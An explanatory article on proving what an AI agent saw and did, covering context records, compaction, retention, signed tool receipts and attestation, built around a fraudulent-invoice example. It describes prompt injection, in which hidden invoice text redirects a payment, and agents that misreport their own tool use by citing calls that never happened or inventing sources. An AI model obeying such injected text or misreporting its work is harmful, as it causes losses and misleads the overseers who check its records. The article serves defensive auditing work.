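# Proving what an AI agent saw, limiting what it can do and reconstructing what it did

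## What an AI agent is, and the three questions asked about it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. Unlike a chatbot, which only gives a person text, an agent can search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or order a payment, and it may take dozens of such steps before anyone looks at the outcome. The operator is the company that deploys the agent, the provider serves the model, and a tool provider runs a service that the agent calls, such as a mail host or a bank.

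Agents save labour because nobody has to supervise each step. For the same reason, when an agent does something it should not have done, as several did in 2026, there is often no witness, and the people answerable for it must rely on whatever records the system left. Regulation of high-risk AI already relies on good records, but Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) argue in *HANSARD*, a proposed design for investigating systems of many agents, that nobody has yet built the means to produce them.

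### One turn of the loop

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls and returns the results. The context is everything the harness gives the model for one step, including instructions, documents and earlier results.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex is a well-documented example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness first builds a list of standing instructions, definitions of the tools the model may request, a description of the local environment and the user's message. Messages in the list have a role that indicates how much weight their text should have. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. The provider's server arranges the list into a single prompt and converts it into tokens, the numbered pieces of text on which a model operates, and the model generates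 more tokens in reply.

That reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call. The harness, not the model, carries out the call. It then appends the request and its output to the list and sends the whole list back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, documents the same cycle for its own agent toolkit. If the toolkit's harness refuses a tool call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not continue. When the context nears its maximum size, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. The transcript of a long session can therefore differ from the context the model had when it acted.

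### An invoice with a changed account number

Suppose a company runs an agent that pays its suppliers. An email arrives with an invoice attached. The harness puts the company's instructions, the tool definitions and a notice of the email into the context, and the model requests the attachment. The harness adds the text of the invoice to the context. The model then requests the matching purchase order, the company's record of what it ordered and at what price. The harness fetches it, the amounts match, and the model requests a payment to the account printed on the invoice. The harness sends the payment request to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model reports that it has paid.

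An invoice arrives that is correct except for the bank account, which belongs to a thief. The agent finds the purchase order and pays the invoice. Three weeks later, the supplier asks where its money is.

The thief could have done this in two ways. *A2AS* (2025), a proposed set of security controls for agents, describes one of them in a use case where hidden text in a genuine-looking invoice causes the assistant to replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. This is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a document or tool result as an instruction although nobody with authority gave it.

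The other way needs no instruction. The invoice carries the wrong account number, and the agent uses it as the company told it to use account numbers. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, discuss a similar email, which requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The email contains no rogue command, so the danger depends on whether the statement is true, which the agent may be unable to check. They also wrote thousands of emails in pairs that were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authorisation the user had not given. Two of Meta's injection detectors, given only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

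After the loss, most of what the company, the supplier, the bank and perhaps an insurer will want to know comes under three questions.

- **What did the agent see?** The invoice may have arrived with the false number in it. Someone may have changed it between the mailbox and the model. Or the context may have held the right number and the model wrote down another.
- **What could it do?** Perhaps the agent was free to pay any account in any amount, or perhaps it should have been unable to pay an account that the company had never used before.
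- **What did it do, and why?** This takes in which calls it made and in what order, whether it ever looked up the supplier's stored details, and whether it would have paid the thief if that one line of the invoice had been different.

Other writers divide the questions differently. *Right to History* (2026) asks how people can know what happened, prove it to third parties and verify that the agent stayed within its authorised bounds. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five dimensions, including whether an investigator can recover the actions and whether the evidence is intact. Sardianos and colleagues distinguish what happened, what caused it and who is answerable, and hold that each needs its own standard of evidence. Separating answerability from the other two seems right, because a flawless record might show that the altered number caused the loss and still leave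 open whether the company, the supplier or the bank should bear it.

### Why ordinary logs and permissions fall short

The company already has logs and permissions. The mail server recorded the message, the bank recorded the payment order, and an access system lists what the agent's account may do. This would nearly be enough for a conventional payment program, because a programmer fixed its sequence of steps in advance and anyone can read the code to find out why it paid.

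An agent's model picks the next step at run time, so the same agent may take a different path on the same task tomorrow. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) apply this to permissions, arguing that many violations arise from a sequence of steps in which no single step looks wrong. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless, but reading confidential records and then emailing an outsider may be a leak. Access control can remove a whole category of action, but most implementations don't consider earlier steps. In the invoice case, the agent is meant to read mail, look up orders and pay suppliers, and the problem is a payment that takes its account number from an email. The company could withdraw the payment tool, but the agent could then no longer pay suppliers. An instruction never to pay an unfamiliar account would make a bad payment less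 likely but would not block it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never executes the data. A language model has no such separation because it receives its instructions and the invoice as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token. Role labels and warnings mark which text is instruction and which is data, but they do not enforce the distinction, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. Even a complete log of the context therefore does not show an investigator which sentence the model followed as an instruction.

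The agent also acts under someone else's credentials, so the thief can use it to reach a company bank account that the thief couldn't access directly. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges induces to act for them. The bank's log will accurately show a valid order from an authorised customer, but not how the order came about.

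The standard tools don't fill the gap. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) points out that OAuth, the common standard for giving software access to an account, establishes who the agent is but not which tools it currently has or which model it runs. This matters because outside tool servers can change the list of tools they offer in the middle of a conversation, as Bolin mentions in passing. Zhou also analysed 10,796 traces from an Nvidia research assistant, stored in the format of OpenTelemetry, the usual standard for recording what software does. Anyone with access to the storage could edit, delete or reorder entries unnoticed. The entries named functions but not verified agents, and they held the full inputs and outputs in readable form, which is a privacy risk.

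### Hashes, signatures and who keeps them

Most of the proposed remedies rest on two old cryptographic tools. The first, a hash, is a short, fixed-length string that a public procedure computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one digit of a bank account number in the file changes the string, and there is no known practical way to construct a second file with the same string as the first. A company that stored an invoice's hash on Monday can therefore show on Friday that the file hasn't changed.

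A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys, one that the signer keeps secret and one that the signer publishes. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the secret key's holder signed exactly this data.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out the limits of hashes and signatures, which are easy to overrate. A hash supports the claim that a stored item still matches its earlier fingerprint, but not that the item is true or that nothing is missing. The thief's invoice, for example, would still match its own hash. A signature supports the claim that a certain key signed, provided that the key belongs to the person named and nobody has stolen it. It does not establish that the signer was honest or had the authority to approve anything.

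It also matters who keeps the evidence. If the company alone holds the log and the hashes, it can rewrite an entry and compute fresh hashes for everything after it. More simply, it can leave an awkward step out of the log. Sardianos and colleagues assume that the suspects write the record, and they include agents that anticipate an investigation and logging systems that are part of the conspiracy. An invoice agent's log can be unreliable even without a conspiracy, because the misconfigured harness that caused the error is often the same software that wrote the log. Brömme counts an agent's own report as useful but insufficient, and rates evidence as weaker when one party controls the agents, the logging, the signing keys and the audit. By that reasoning, a confirmation that the bank signed with its own key is stronger evidence than the company's note that it paid, because the company could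 not have produced the confirmation alone.

### From visibility to three requirements

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked a more basic question about how outsiders could learn where, why, how and by whom agents were being used. They assessed identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring that flags or blocks bad behaviour, and activity logs for working out afterwards who did what. They also noted that some parties can see more than others. The operator can in principle see everything that goes into and out of the agent, though it may choose not to store it for privacy reasons. A tool provider sees only the requests to its own service, so the bank in the example sees a payment order but not the invoice behind it.

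By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards evidence that an outsider can check. *Right to History* complains that academia and industry "have built the policy layer but not the evidence layer". Zhou's paper, from the same year, tries to say what the minimum would be. It proposes three requirements:

- **Capability integrity.** A cryptographic credential ties the agent's identity to its model and to every tool it can call. Any change to that set voids the credential until a person or organisation authorises the agent again.
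- **Behavioural verifiability.** Someone else can verify that the agent ran the computation it declared, for instance through special hardware or by running the recorded input through the declared model again.
- **Interaction auditability.** Every exchange between agents, or between an agent and a person, leaves a tamper-evident record that is good enough to reconstruct events.

To argue that an operator needs all of them, Zhou lists twelve attacks and counts how many stay open when one requirement is missing.

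| Missing requirement | Attacks left open | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Capability integrity | 6 | An agent gains a tool unnoticed; someone swaps a tool's code; an agent grants more authority than it has; a forged chain of certificates; delegation that runs too deep; agents that pool their credentials |
| Behavioural verifiability | 3 | Someone swaps the model; agents in a chain dispute the blame; output that leaks data through planted links |
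| Interaction auditability | 4 | Someone edits the log afterwards; agents in a chain dispute the blame; injected text corrupts a result; injected instructions persist through later stages |

The counts add up to thirteen because they include the dispute over blame twice. Between six and ten attacks remain possible when two requirements are missing, and none do when all three are in place.

The zero is somewhat suspect because Zhou chose the attacks. The table shows that the requirements cover this list, but not that the list is complete. The counts are also not entirely consistent. A later table in the same paper treats the dispute over blame as resolved even without behavioural verifiability, which would cut that row from three to two. Zhou checked nine of the twelve with automated tests of the algorithms, but acknowledges that this is not the same as facing real attackers. A working system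 of five agents provides stronger evidence. It detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged against it and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs, and it added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about a minute.

The definition of "left open" is also generous to the system. The two attacks through injected text count as closed because the records let an investigator trace them afterwards, even though the system does not prevent them. The altered invoice most resembles these attacks, so the thief could still get paid with all three requirements in force.

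Zhou's requirements only partly match the three questions about the invoice. Capability integrity concerns what the agent could do, but covers only part of it, because a credential that lists a payment tool does not restrict which accounts the tool may pay. Interaction auditability covers what the agent did and, because the records include hashes of the inputs, some of what it saw. Behavioural verifiability concerns which model did the work. The company might not think to ask that, but an investigator has to establish it before a re-run of the agent can explain anything.

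None of the three requires an input to be genuine. Zhou acknowledges that the framework governs an agent's identity and capabilities, not the content of the data that passes through it. Perfect records would prove that the agent received an invoice with the thief's account number on it, but the company would need evidence from outside the agent to establish whether the supplier ever sent that invoice.

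## Recording what was put in front of the model

To prove what the agent received, the company needs a context record, which is a stored copy or fingerprint of exactly what the harness supplied to the model at one step. Each task needs more than one record, because text in the context at the third step may be gone by the thirtieth.

### What enters the context

The request that starts a task is often a small part of what the model receives. The context can also hold any of the following:

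- the system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions
- an automatic trigger, such as the notice of a new email, when no user is present
- descriptions of the tools, some of which come from outside tool providers
- tool results, such as the text of an attachment or an error message
- passages that a search system picked out of a larger collection of documents
- memory, meaning notes saved in earlier sessions
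- messages from other agents
- summaries that replace older text once the context fills up

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) advises developers and operators to keep complete inputs and outputs by default, along with the model's written reasoning, timestamps, the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. It also recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness, because a fault there can look like the model's mistake. For instance, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because some of the error messages never reached it.

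### Available, retrieved, supplied and influential

The company keeps the supplier's correct bank details in a supplier file. After the loss, someone will ask whether the agent "had" those details, which could mean four things:

- Available: the agent could have requested the file.
- Retrieved: a tool or search system fetched it.
- Supplied: its text was in the context when the model chose to pay.
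- Influential: the model would have acted differently without it.

A context record directly supports only claims about what the model was given. It is partial evidence of what else was available, because the tool descriptions show what the model could have requested. Whether a lookup would have worked at the time depends on the agent's permissions and the state of the file, and the context may not include either. A retrieval log can't replace the context record, because a search system may fetch twenty passages and the harness may pass only five of them to the model.

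It is harder to establish whether text in the context influenced the agent. The direct test is to run the agent again without that text. The model's written reasoning can also give a hint. Ezell and colleagues list reasoning and outputs as evidence of errors such as overlooking an input. They do not expect prompts and documents alone to show these errors, but they caution that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced the action.

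Proving that an agent saw something is much easier than proving that it did not. Suppose the company says the agent never saw an email in which the supplier warned of fraud. A single context record containing the email would refute that claim. To support the claim, the company would have to produce the record of every step up to the payment and show that none is missing. It would also have to show that the warning did not reach the agent in another form, such as a line in a memory file, a sentence in a summary or a screenshot that a text search would miss.

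### Where to capture the context

Four parties or components handle the text going to and from the model, and each could keep a copy. One is the gateway, a server through which a company routes all its agents' model requests.

| Capture point | What it can record | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Every message it sends, and the file or tool that each piece came from | Changes that the provider makes after the request arrives |
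| Gateway | Requests and responses of every agent that uses it | The origin of the text, agents that bypass the gateway, and history that the provider stores |
| Provider | The final input, after any edits of its own | Where the harness got the text |
| Tool provider | The request it received and the result it returned | Whether the harness passed the result on whole, and the rest of the context |

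The harness is the natural place to start recording, but its log can be wrong about what the model received. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an option that removes old tool results on Anthropic's servers, before the prompt reaches the model. By default, it starts once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces older results with placeholder text. The operator's own history stays complete, so a harness log could show the invoice even though the server had removed it before the model received the prompt.

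The example response in Anthropic's documentation gives the number of tool uses and tokens that the server cleared, but does not identify them. The server clears the oldest results first, so an investigator could probably work out which ones were cleared if the harness saved both the settings and the counts. Tools that run on the provider's side leave another gap. A web search can involve several internal calls within a single request from the harness, which then has only one record for all of them.

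A gateway's log has the advantage of not being written by the agent's harness, but it may be incomplete. OpenAI lets a harness refer to an earlier response by its identifier and send only the new message, and the gateway's copy of the request then lacks nearly all of the context. The provider's copy would establish what the model received, if the provider kept it. An operator that wants usable evidence should therefore save each request as it leaves the harness, the editing settings, and the provider's whole response.

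### Summaries that replace the evidence

Providers use the term "compaction" for shortening the history when the context fills up. When compaction runs in the operator's own software, a summary replaces the entire message history. Anthropic's documented example shrinks nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000, and the operator can have a cheaper model write the summary. Anthropic considers this method less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details, which would include a bank account number. When compaction runs on the provider's servers, as described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the API stores the summary in a block and drops every message before that block from later requests.

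Suppose the invoice agent works through a hundred invoices in one session, and compaction replaces the earlier context with a summary. The summary might keep the line "invoice checked against purchase order, pay to account ending 7093" but omit the invoice itself. The model would then receive the thief's account number as an established fact, with no sign that it came from an email. A context record from after the compaction would contain that line but could not show where it came from.

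OpenAI's compaction leaves even less to read, because it produces an encrypted item that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway* describes the result as the user's messages followed by one such item, which replaces everything else. By that description, the invoice would end up inside the encrypted item because it arrived as a tool result. OpenAI also suggests that developers drop the items that came before the latest compaction to keep requests small, but an operator that deletes them from its only copy destroys the evidence.

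The operator can avoid most of this loss by saving the history before each compaction and noting which steps each summary replaced. The operator should treat memory files the same way, because Anthropic's tools warn the model before clearing old results so it can copy important information into memory.

### Full text or a hash

An investigator can read the account number only from a full copy of the context, but a full copy is bulky and full of private information. A hash takes up almost no space and does not expose a long document, but it can only confirm or rule out a match with a file that somebody still has. If the company kept the hash of the invoice but lost the invoice itself, the supplier could produce the genuine one and show that the hashes differ. That would prove that the agent received some other file, but not which account number was on it. A bare hash also protects short items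 poorly, since anyone can hash every possible account number until one matches.

Storing both takes less space than it might seem. A harness that adds 2,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, and sends the whole message list every time, transmits 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The operator can store each message once, under its hash, and record each step as an ordered list of hashes. Anyone with these records and the stored messages can then rebuild the input to any step exactly.

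Operators should save the text of a web page when it arrives, because the address alone doesn't establish what the model saw. Fetching the page again during a dispute shows only what the site now serves to the investigator. The owner may have edited the page since, and a site can serve different text depending on the visitor's location, login or software, so an attacker could show the injected instruction only to agents. The harness may also have passed only part of the page to the model. If the operator stored a hash of the original text, a matching second fetch would confirm what that text was, but a mismatch would leave it unknown. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company's web fetch tool returns the page content in the API response, so the operator can save it from there.

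### What common trace formats record

A trace in the common OpenTelemetry format consists of spans, each describing one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define fields for most of a context record: the system instructions, the input messages in the order the model received them, the tool definitions, the output, and each tool call's arguments and result.

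But all of those fields are optional, and under the conventions, software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are large and sensitive. A default trace of the fraudulent payment would probably include the model's name, the token counts and the name of the payment tool, but not the invoice or the account number. Some traces contain more, and the Nvidia traces that Zhou analysed included full inputs and outputs. Even such a trace can omit part of the context, because the software may truncate messages and the entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score.

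For production systems with bulky or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. The document does not yet define a common format for that reference and has a to-do note in its place. It also allows operators to add code that alters messages before the trace records them, for example to remove personal data. The trace may then differ from what the model received, so an investigator would need to know about every alteration.

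The format is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), work on it began in April 2024 with basics such as model names, token usage and response times, and version 1.37 replaced separate events for each message with combined fields for the whole history. Software built for earlier versions is supposed to keep its old output by default, so two products that both support the standard may record different things. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the conventions were still labelled "Development" in the new repository, which had no official release by 21 August.

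### How long providers keep a copy

An operator that kept no records may hope that the provider did. The default retention periods in the table come from the data guides of OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's *Abuse monitoring*, and the equivalent policy of Google Cloud, which also sells access to other companies' models.

| Service | How long it keeps prompts and responses by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; at least 30 days for responses that the Responses API stores; until deletion for stored conversations |
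| Anthropic API | Not at all for most models; 30 days for the Mythos and Fable models; until deletion for agent sessions that Anthropic hosts |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days |
| Google Cloud | Up to 30 days for the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models; for most Google models, only prompts that raise suspicion, for up to 90 days |

Anthropic's pages differ slightly on data retention. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* promises deletion within 30 days, whereas the developer documentation says the company does not retain conversation content by default. Both allow Anthropic to keep content flagged by its safety systems for up to two years. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the 30-day rule for Anthropic's strongest models, in force since 9 June 2026, is needed to detect attacks that become visible only across many requests.

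Providers keep most of these logs to catch misuse, and an operator may not be able to get a copy. Google offers a separate log that belongs to the customer. Google's *Data logging and sharing* states that this log is on by default for one Gemini interface and, in projects created since 26 October 2026, for another. Entries last 55 days unless the customer picks a shorter period or saves them to a dataset.

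Approved customers can also arrange for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps little or nothing, with some exceptions. Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API* says that requests using Google Search results remain in storage for 30 days and that customers cannot turn this off. External tool servers have their own retention policies.

In the invoice case, the supplier complains after three weeks, about nine days before a 30-day log is deleted. If the supplier had allowed 60 days for payment, even Google's 55-day log would have been deleted before anyone noticed the problem. The operator therefore needs its own copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend longer storage for agents that help with financial decisions or can access accounts for making purchases.

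### The record of the payment step

Suppose the supplier's real account ends in 4410 and the thief's in 7093. The agent has read the attachment in step 1 and the purchase order in step 2, and in step 3 the model requests the payment. A good record of step 3 would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run, step and time | Run 5518, step 3, 14:02:11 |
| Model and settings | Model version, temperature, random seed |
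| System prompt | Full text, including the instruction to pay invoices that match a purchase order |
| Trigger | Notice of the email, with sender and message identifier |
| Tool descriptions | Read attachment; look up purchase order; look up supplier; pay |
| Tool result from step 1 | Invoice text: €8,400, account ending 7093; hash of the attached file; hash of the extracted text |
| Tool result from step 2 | Purchase order: €8,400, no bank details |
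| Memory, other agents, summaries | None |
| Edits by the provider | None reported |
| Model's output | Request to pay €8,400 to the account ending 7093 |
| Hash of the whole request | One string that covers everything the harness sent |

The thief's number, which ends in 7093, appears in both the invoice text and the payment request, so the model did not miscopy it. Nothing in the record marks the number as wrong. To discover the alteration, someone has to compare it with the supplier file, where the number ends in 4410.

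The tool descriptions show that the model could have looked up the supplier. The list covers the whole run and contains no result from such a lookup, and the provider reported no edits. If the record is complete, the harness never supplied the correct details.

The hash of the attached file helps show where the invoice was altered. If it matches the hash of the copy on the mail server, the false number was already in the invoice when the email reached the mailbox. If the mail server's copy has 4410 on it, someone or something changed the file inside the company. The separate hash of the extracted text matters because a PDF can contain text that a person would not see on the page. The company should also keep the original file, so an investigator can repeat the extraction and check whether it produces the same text.

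## Proving that a recorded input is genuine

The record of step 3 contains an invoice with an account number ending in 7093. The company's harness wrote that record, so the supplier has only the company's word that the invoice arrived in that form. A receipt is a signed statement of a tool call's inputs and output. How strongly it supports the company's claim depends mainly on who signed it.

### How a signed tool receipt works

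Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses receipts to catch agents that misreport their own tool use. A model may say that it searched a mailbox when it did not, or that it found five emails when the search returned three. The design relies on the fact that the harness, not the model, runs the tools:

1. The model requests a tool call and the harness runs it.
2. The harness hashes the input and the raw output. It also notes the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts from the output, such as a sender or a price.
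3. The harness signs the receipt with a key that the model never receives, and stores it.
4. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier, along with an instruction to label each claim in its answer. The labels separate, for example, what a tool returned from what the model inferred.
5. A checking program looks up the receipt that each claim cites, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the stored count and facts.
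6. The user gets the answer with trust levels attached, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

Suppose the invoice agent reports that it compared the account number with the supplier file. The checker flags the claim because there is no receipt for a supplier lookup. If the agent reports only that the invoice lists an account ending in 7093, the claim passes because the invoice does list that number.

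The signature may protect less than Basu intends. The paper describes the result count as signed, but the printed formula includes only the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. If the signature follows that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count or the extracted facts unnoticed, unless the checker recomputed them from the saved output.

Basu tested the design on 1,800 scripted scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The checker caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. It raised false alarms in 4% of the clean scenarios and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. For comparison, asking the model twice and flagging any differences caught 45% of the errors and took several seconds.

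Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of error average 87%, and the two figures should match because each kind was equally common. The failure to detect 6% of the invented tool calls is also odd, since looking up a receipt that does not exist should always fail.

A larger concern is that the results may not carry over to real agents. Basu inserted the errors, and real mistakes may be subtler. The design also depends on the model labelling its statements accurately. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the requested labels, depending on the model, and a model that labelled its guesses as tool output could get some of them past the checker. The checker would still catch missing receipts and wrong counts, because those checks do not need the labels.

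A similar system had a much higher rate of false alarms when tested on live agents. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) ran 60 agent turns through real tool servers, some of which were deliberately made to fail or crash. The checker flagged 25 of the 26 turns with unsupported claims, but also 13 of the 34 sound ones. With that many false alarms, people might soon start ignoring the warnings.

### Who holds the signing key

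Basu's receipts use an HMAC, a keyed hash created and checked with the same secret key. This is enough for a harness that checks its own model, but the supplier cannot check a receipt without the company's key. Even with the key, the supplier would learn only that someone who held it made the receipt. The company could have made one at any time, so a shared-key signature convinces only people who trust everyone with the key.

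A public-key signature avoids this because the supplier can check it without being able to make one. Maxwell's system uses such signatures and keeps the secret key in a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. A hijacked agent can't forge receipts as long as it can't read the key or reach tools by another route. However, the company still runs that program and could use it to sign anything.

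*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the tool provider sign instead. In its scheme, Sello, the agent presents an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The provider carries out the call and writes a receipt with hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and each receipt is under half a kilobyte.

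For the invoice, the mail host would sign a receipt for the attachment it returned, and the bank would sign one for the payment order it received. The company could not forge either receipt. It would still need its stored copy of the invoice, because the mail host's receipt contains only a hash. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so an insurer would have to rely on the company to hand over all of them.

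The main obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026, admitting that services have no particular reason to sign receipts. An agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a provider that colludes with the operator can sign a false one. Figuera also says that none of seven rival schemes has the called service sign. But Figuera describes one of them, Signet, as letting the tool server sign its responses with its own key, so the idea may be less unusual than the comparison suggests.

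A receipt from the mail host shows what was in the mailbox, but not who wrote the invoice. The supplier would have to sign the invoice to prove who wrote it. The company would need to learn the supplier's public key through some earlier, trusted contact, because a thief can also make a key and sign with it. The company would also have to hold back unsigned invoices, or the thief could leave the signature off.

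### Attestation at the model provider's interface

Tool receipts cover the traffic between the harness and its tools. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed evidence for the traffic between the harness and the model provider. AEX adds one field to the provider's ordinary response and leaves the rest unchanged.

The field contains two main commitments, which are hashes that let others check later whether a piece of data has changed. The request commitment covers the request in a standard form, so differences in spacing or field order do not change the hash. The client can cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. With the last option, the commitment also records which of the listed fields were absent, so software in between cannot add one undetected. The client can also include a random number so that outsiders cannot guess a short request from its hash.

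The output commitment covers the complete response. If the response arrives in pieces, each piece feeds into a running hash, so a missing or reordered piece changes the result. The issuer, which may be the provider or a gateway, signs the input and output commitments together. A verifier recomputes both from the saved request and response and checks that they match the signed values. If a trusted intermediary rewrote the request, it can add its own signed statement linking the original request to the new one.

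An AEX attestation of step 3 would make the company's context record much harder to alter undetected. If someone changed 7093 to 4410 in the stored invoice text, the request would no longer match the commitment the provider signed. This protection is largely lost if the company's own gateway issues the attestation, because the company could sign a new version.

Guan is careful about what a valid attestation leaves open. It does not establish any of the following:

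- that the response is true
- that the provider used particular model weights, which needs other kinds of proof
- that the provider added no hidden prompt, private search results or policy text
- that an approved rewriting step was correct or reasonable

The hidden prompt matters for the context record because the request commitment covers what the client sent, which may differ from what the model received. An optional additional commitment can cover the request after documented changes. A valid attestation therefore does not prove that the provider left the invoice in the context when the model ran.

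AEX also does not establish where the harness got the text. Even three weeks after the payment, the company could write a false invoice, send it to the model and receive a valid attestation. A signed time of issue would expose the delay, but AEX makes that optional too.

Verification took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds in Guan's prototype, which ran on a single machine with a simulator in place of the model. The cryptography therefore appears to take little time, but this test doesn't show how the scheme would perform at a real provider.

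### Tying the pieces together

Separate proofs can each be valid and still mislead when combined. Suppose an agent making a payment reports that the account matches the supplier file, and cites a genuine passage from the file that it read in another run last month. The citation and the log of the current run are both accurate, but the agent did not use the passage for this payment.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, use one joint hash to cover the claim's exact position in the agent's output, the exact passage and version of the source, and the sequence of steps that led to the answer. They tried 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to a different claim or run, and the checker caught 1,275. When they moved a claim between records that had only a citation and a separate log, the checks caught 18% of the swaps. Adding a shared run number raised this to 23%,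 and the joint hash raised it to 99%.

The scheme assumes that the software records the run accurately, so it would not detect a false invoice that the harness recorded from the start. It also treats whether a passage supports a claim as a separate question. In one test, the checks rejected all 144 receipts that Hu and colleagues had corrupted, but a simple word-overlap rule for judging support accepted all 16 claims designed to fool it. A better support checker still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims in a separate test.

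Another approach protects the agent's accumulated state. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign each instruction together with a reference to the instruction it came from, so that a verifier can trace a step back to the user's request. They also link each state of the context to the one before:

H(n+1) = SHA-256( H(n) ‖ signature of the tool request ‖ result )

Here H(n) is the hash of the current state, ‖ means joining the data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone later changes the stored result of step 1, every hash after it stops matching. Each context also belongs to a named user or agent, and a sequence number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed request.

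Rajagopalan and Rao use "context" to mean the application's stored history, not the text in the model's context window. Their chain can therefore show that nobody altered the history, but not which parts of it the model received. The chain also accepts the thief's invoice, because the agent fetched it through a properly signed request. They report catching every attack in their own test set with no false alarms, though Rajagopalan's company sells the platform they built the system on.

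### Proving what a website served

Tool providers have to change their systems before they can sign receipts, but a web proof works with an ordinary website without its operator changing anything or knowing about the proof.

TLS, the encryption behind "https", doesn't let a client prove to others what a website sent, because it protects data with keys that both ends of the connection share. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) explains that a client can therefore write any transcript it likes afterwards, so a saved transcript is no better as evidence than a screenshot. To convince someone else, the client needs a witness who takes part in the connection while it is happening, so the company would have to decide in advance which pages might matter in a dispute.

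TLSNotary, an open-source project, provides such a witness in two ways. In the first, the client and the witness carry out the encryption jointly, so neither holds the full session keys. The client can then reveal part of the page, such as an account number, and hide the rest. In the second, a faster proxy mode, the witness connects to the website on the client's behalf and relays the encrypted traffic. Proxy mode requires more trust in the network, and some websites block connections from data centres.

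TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) compares the time each method took to prove a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response:

| Connection | Joint encryption | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 second |

Joint encryption is slow partly because the client has to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection starts. If an agent made 50 separate proofs this way, one after another, they would take 3 to 12 minutes. That is probably too slow for every tool call, but it could be reasonable for the one page that shows a new supplier's bank details.

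In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) applied web proofs to an agent's calls to models and other services. These calls typically took less than three times as long as direct calls. They also built a trading agent that produced evidence for each of its decisions, so users would not have to trust whoever hosted it. The guarantees depend on the outside services behaving as specified.

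Existing proof systems work less well when a gateway or similar service builds the request for the agent. *TrustedARI* (2026), a proposed design for such services, argues that these systems then expose the contents to the service, cannot combine text from several sources, or need a great deal of computation to prove the whole exchange.

Outsiders also have to trust the witness, who could have colluded with the client to invent the session. A company can reduce that risk, but not eliminate it, by using several independent witnesses and requiring most of them to agree. If the company runs the only witness, the supplier has little reason to believe the session was genuine.

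The technology is not yet mature. TLSNotary released its first beta version in November 2026, and an undated roadmap from PSE, the group behind the project, lists support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused. The technology is also too slow for some users. According to TLSNotary, the payment app Peer cut the time for its checks from about 30 seconds to less than one by moving them from web proofs to trusted hardware, a protected part of a processor that signs evidence of what it runs.

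### Signed images and other media

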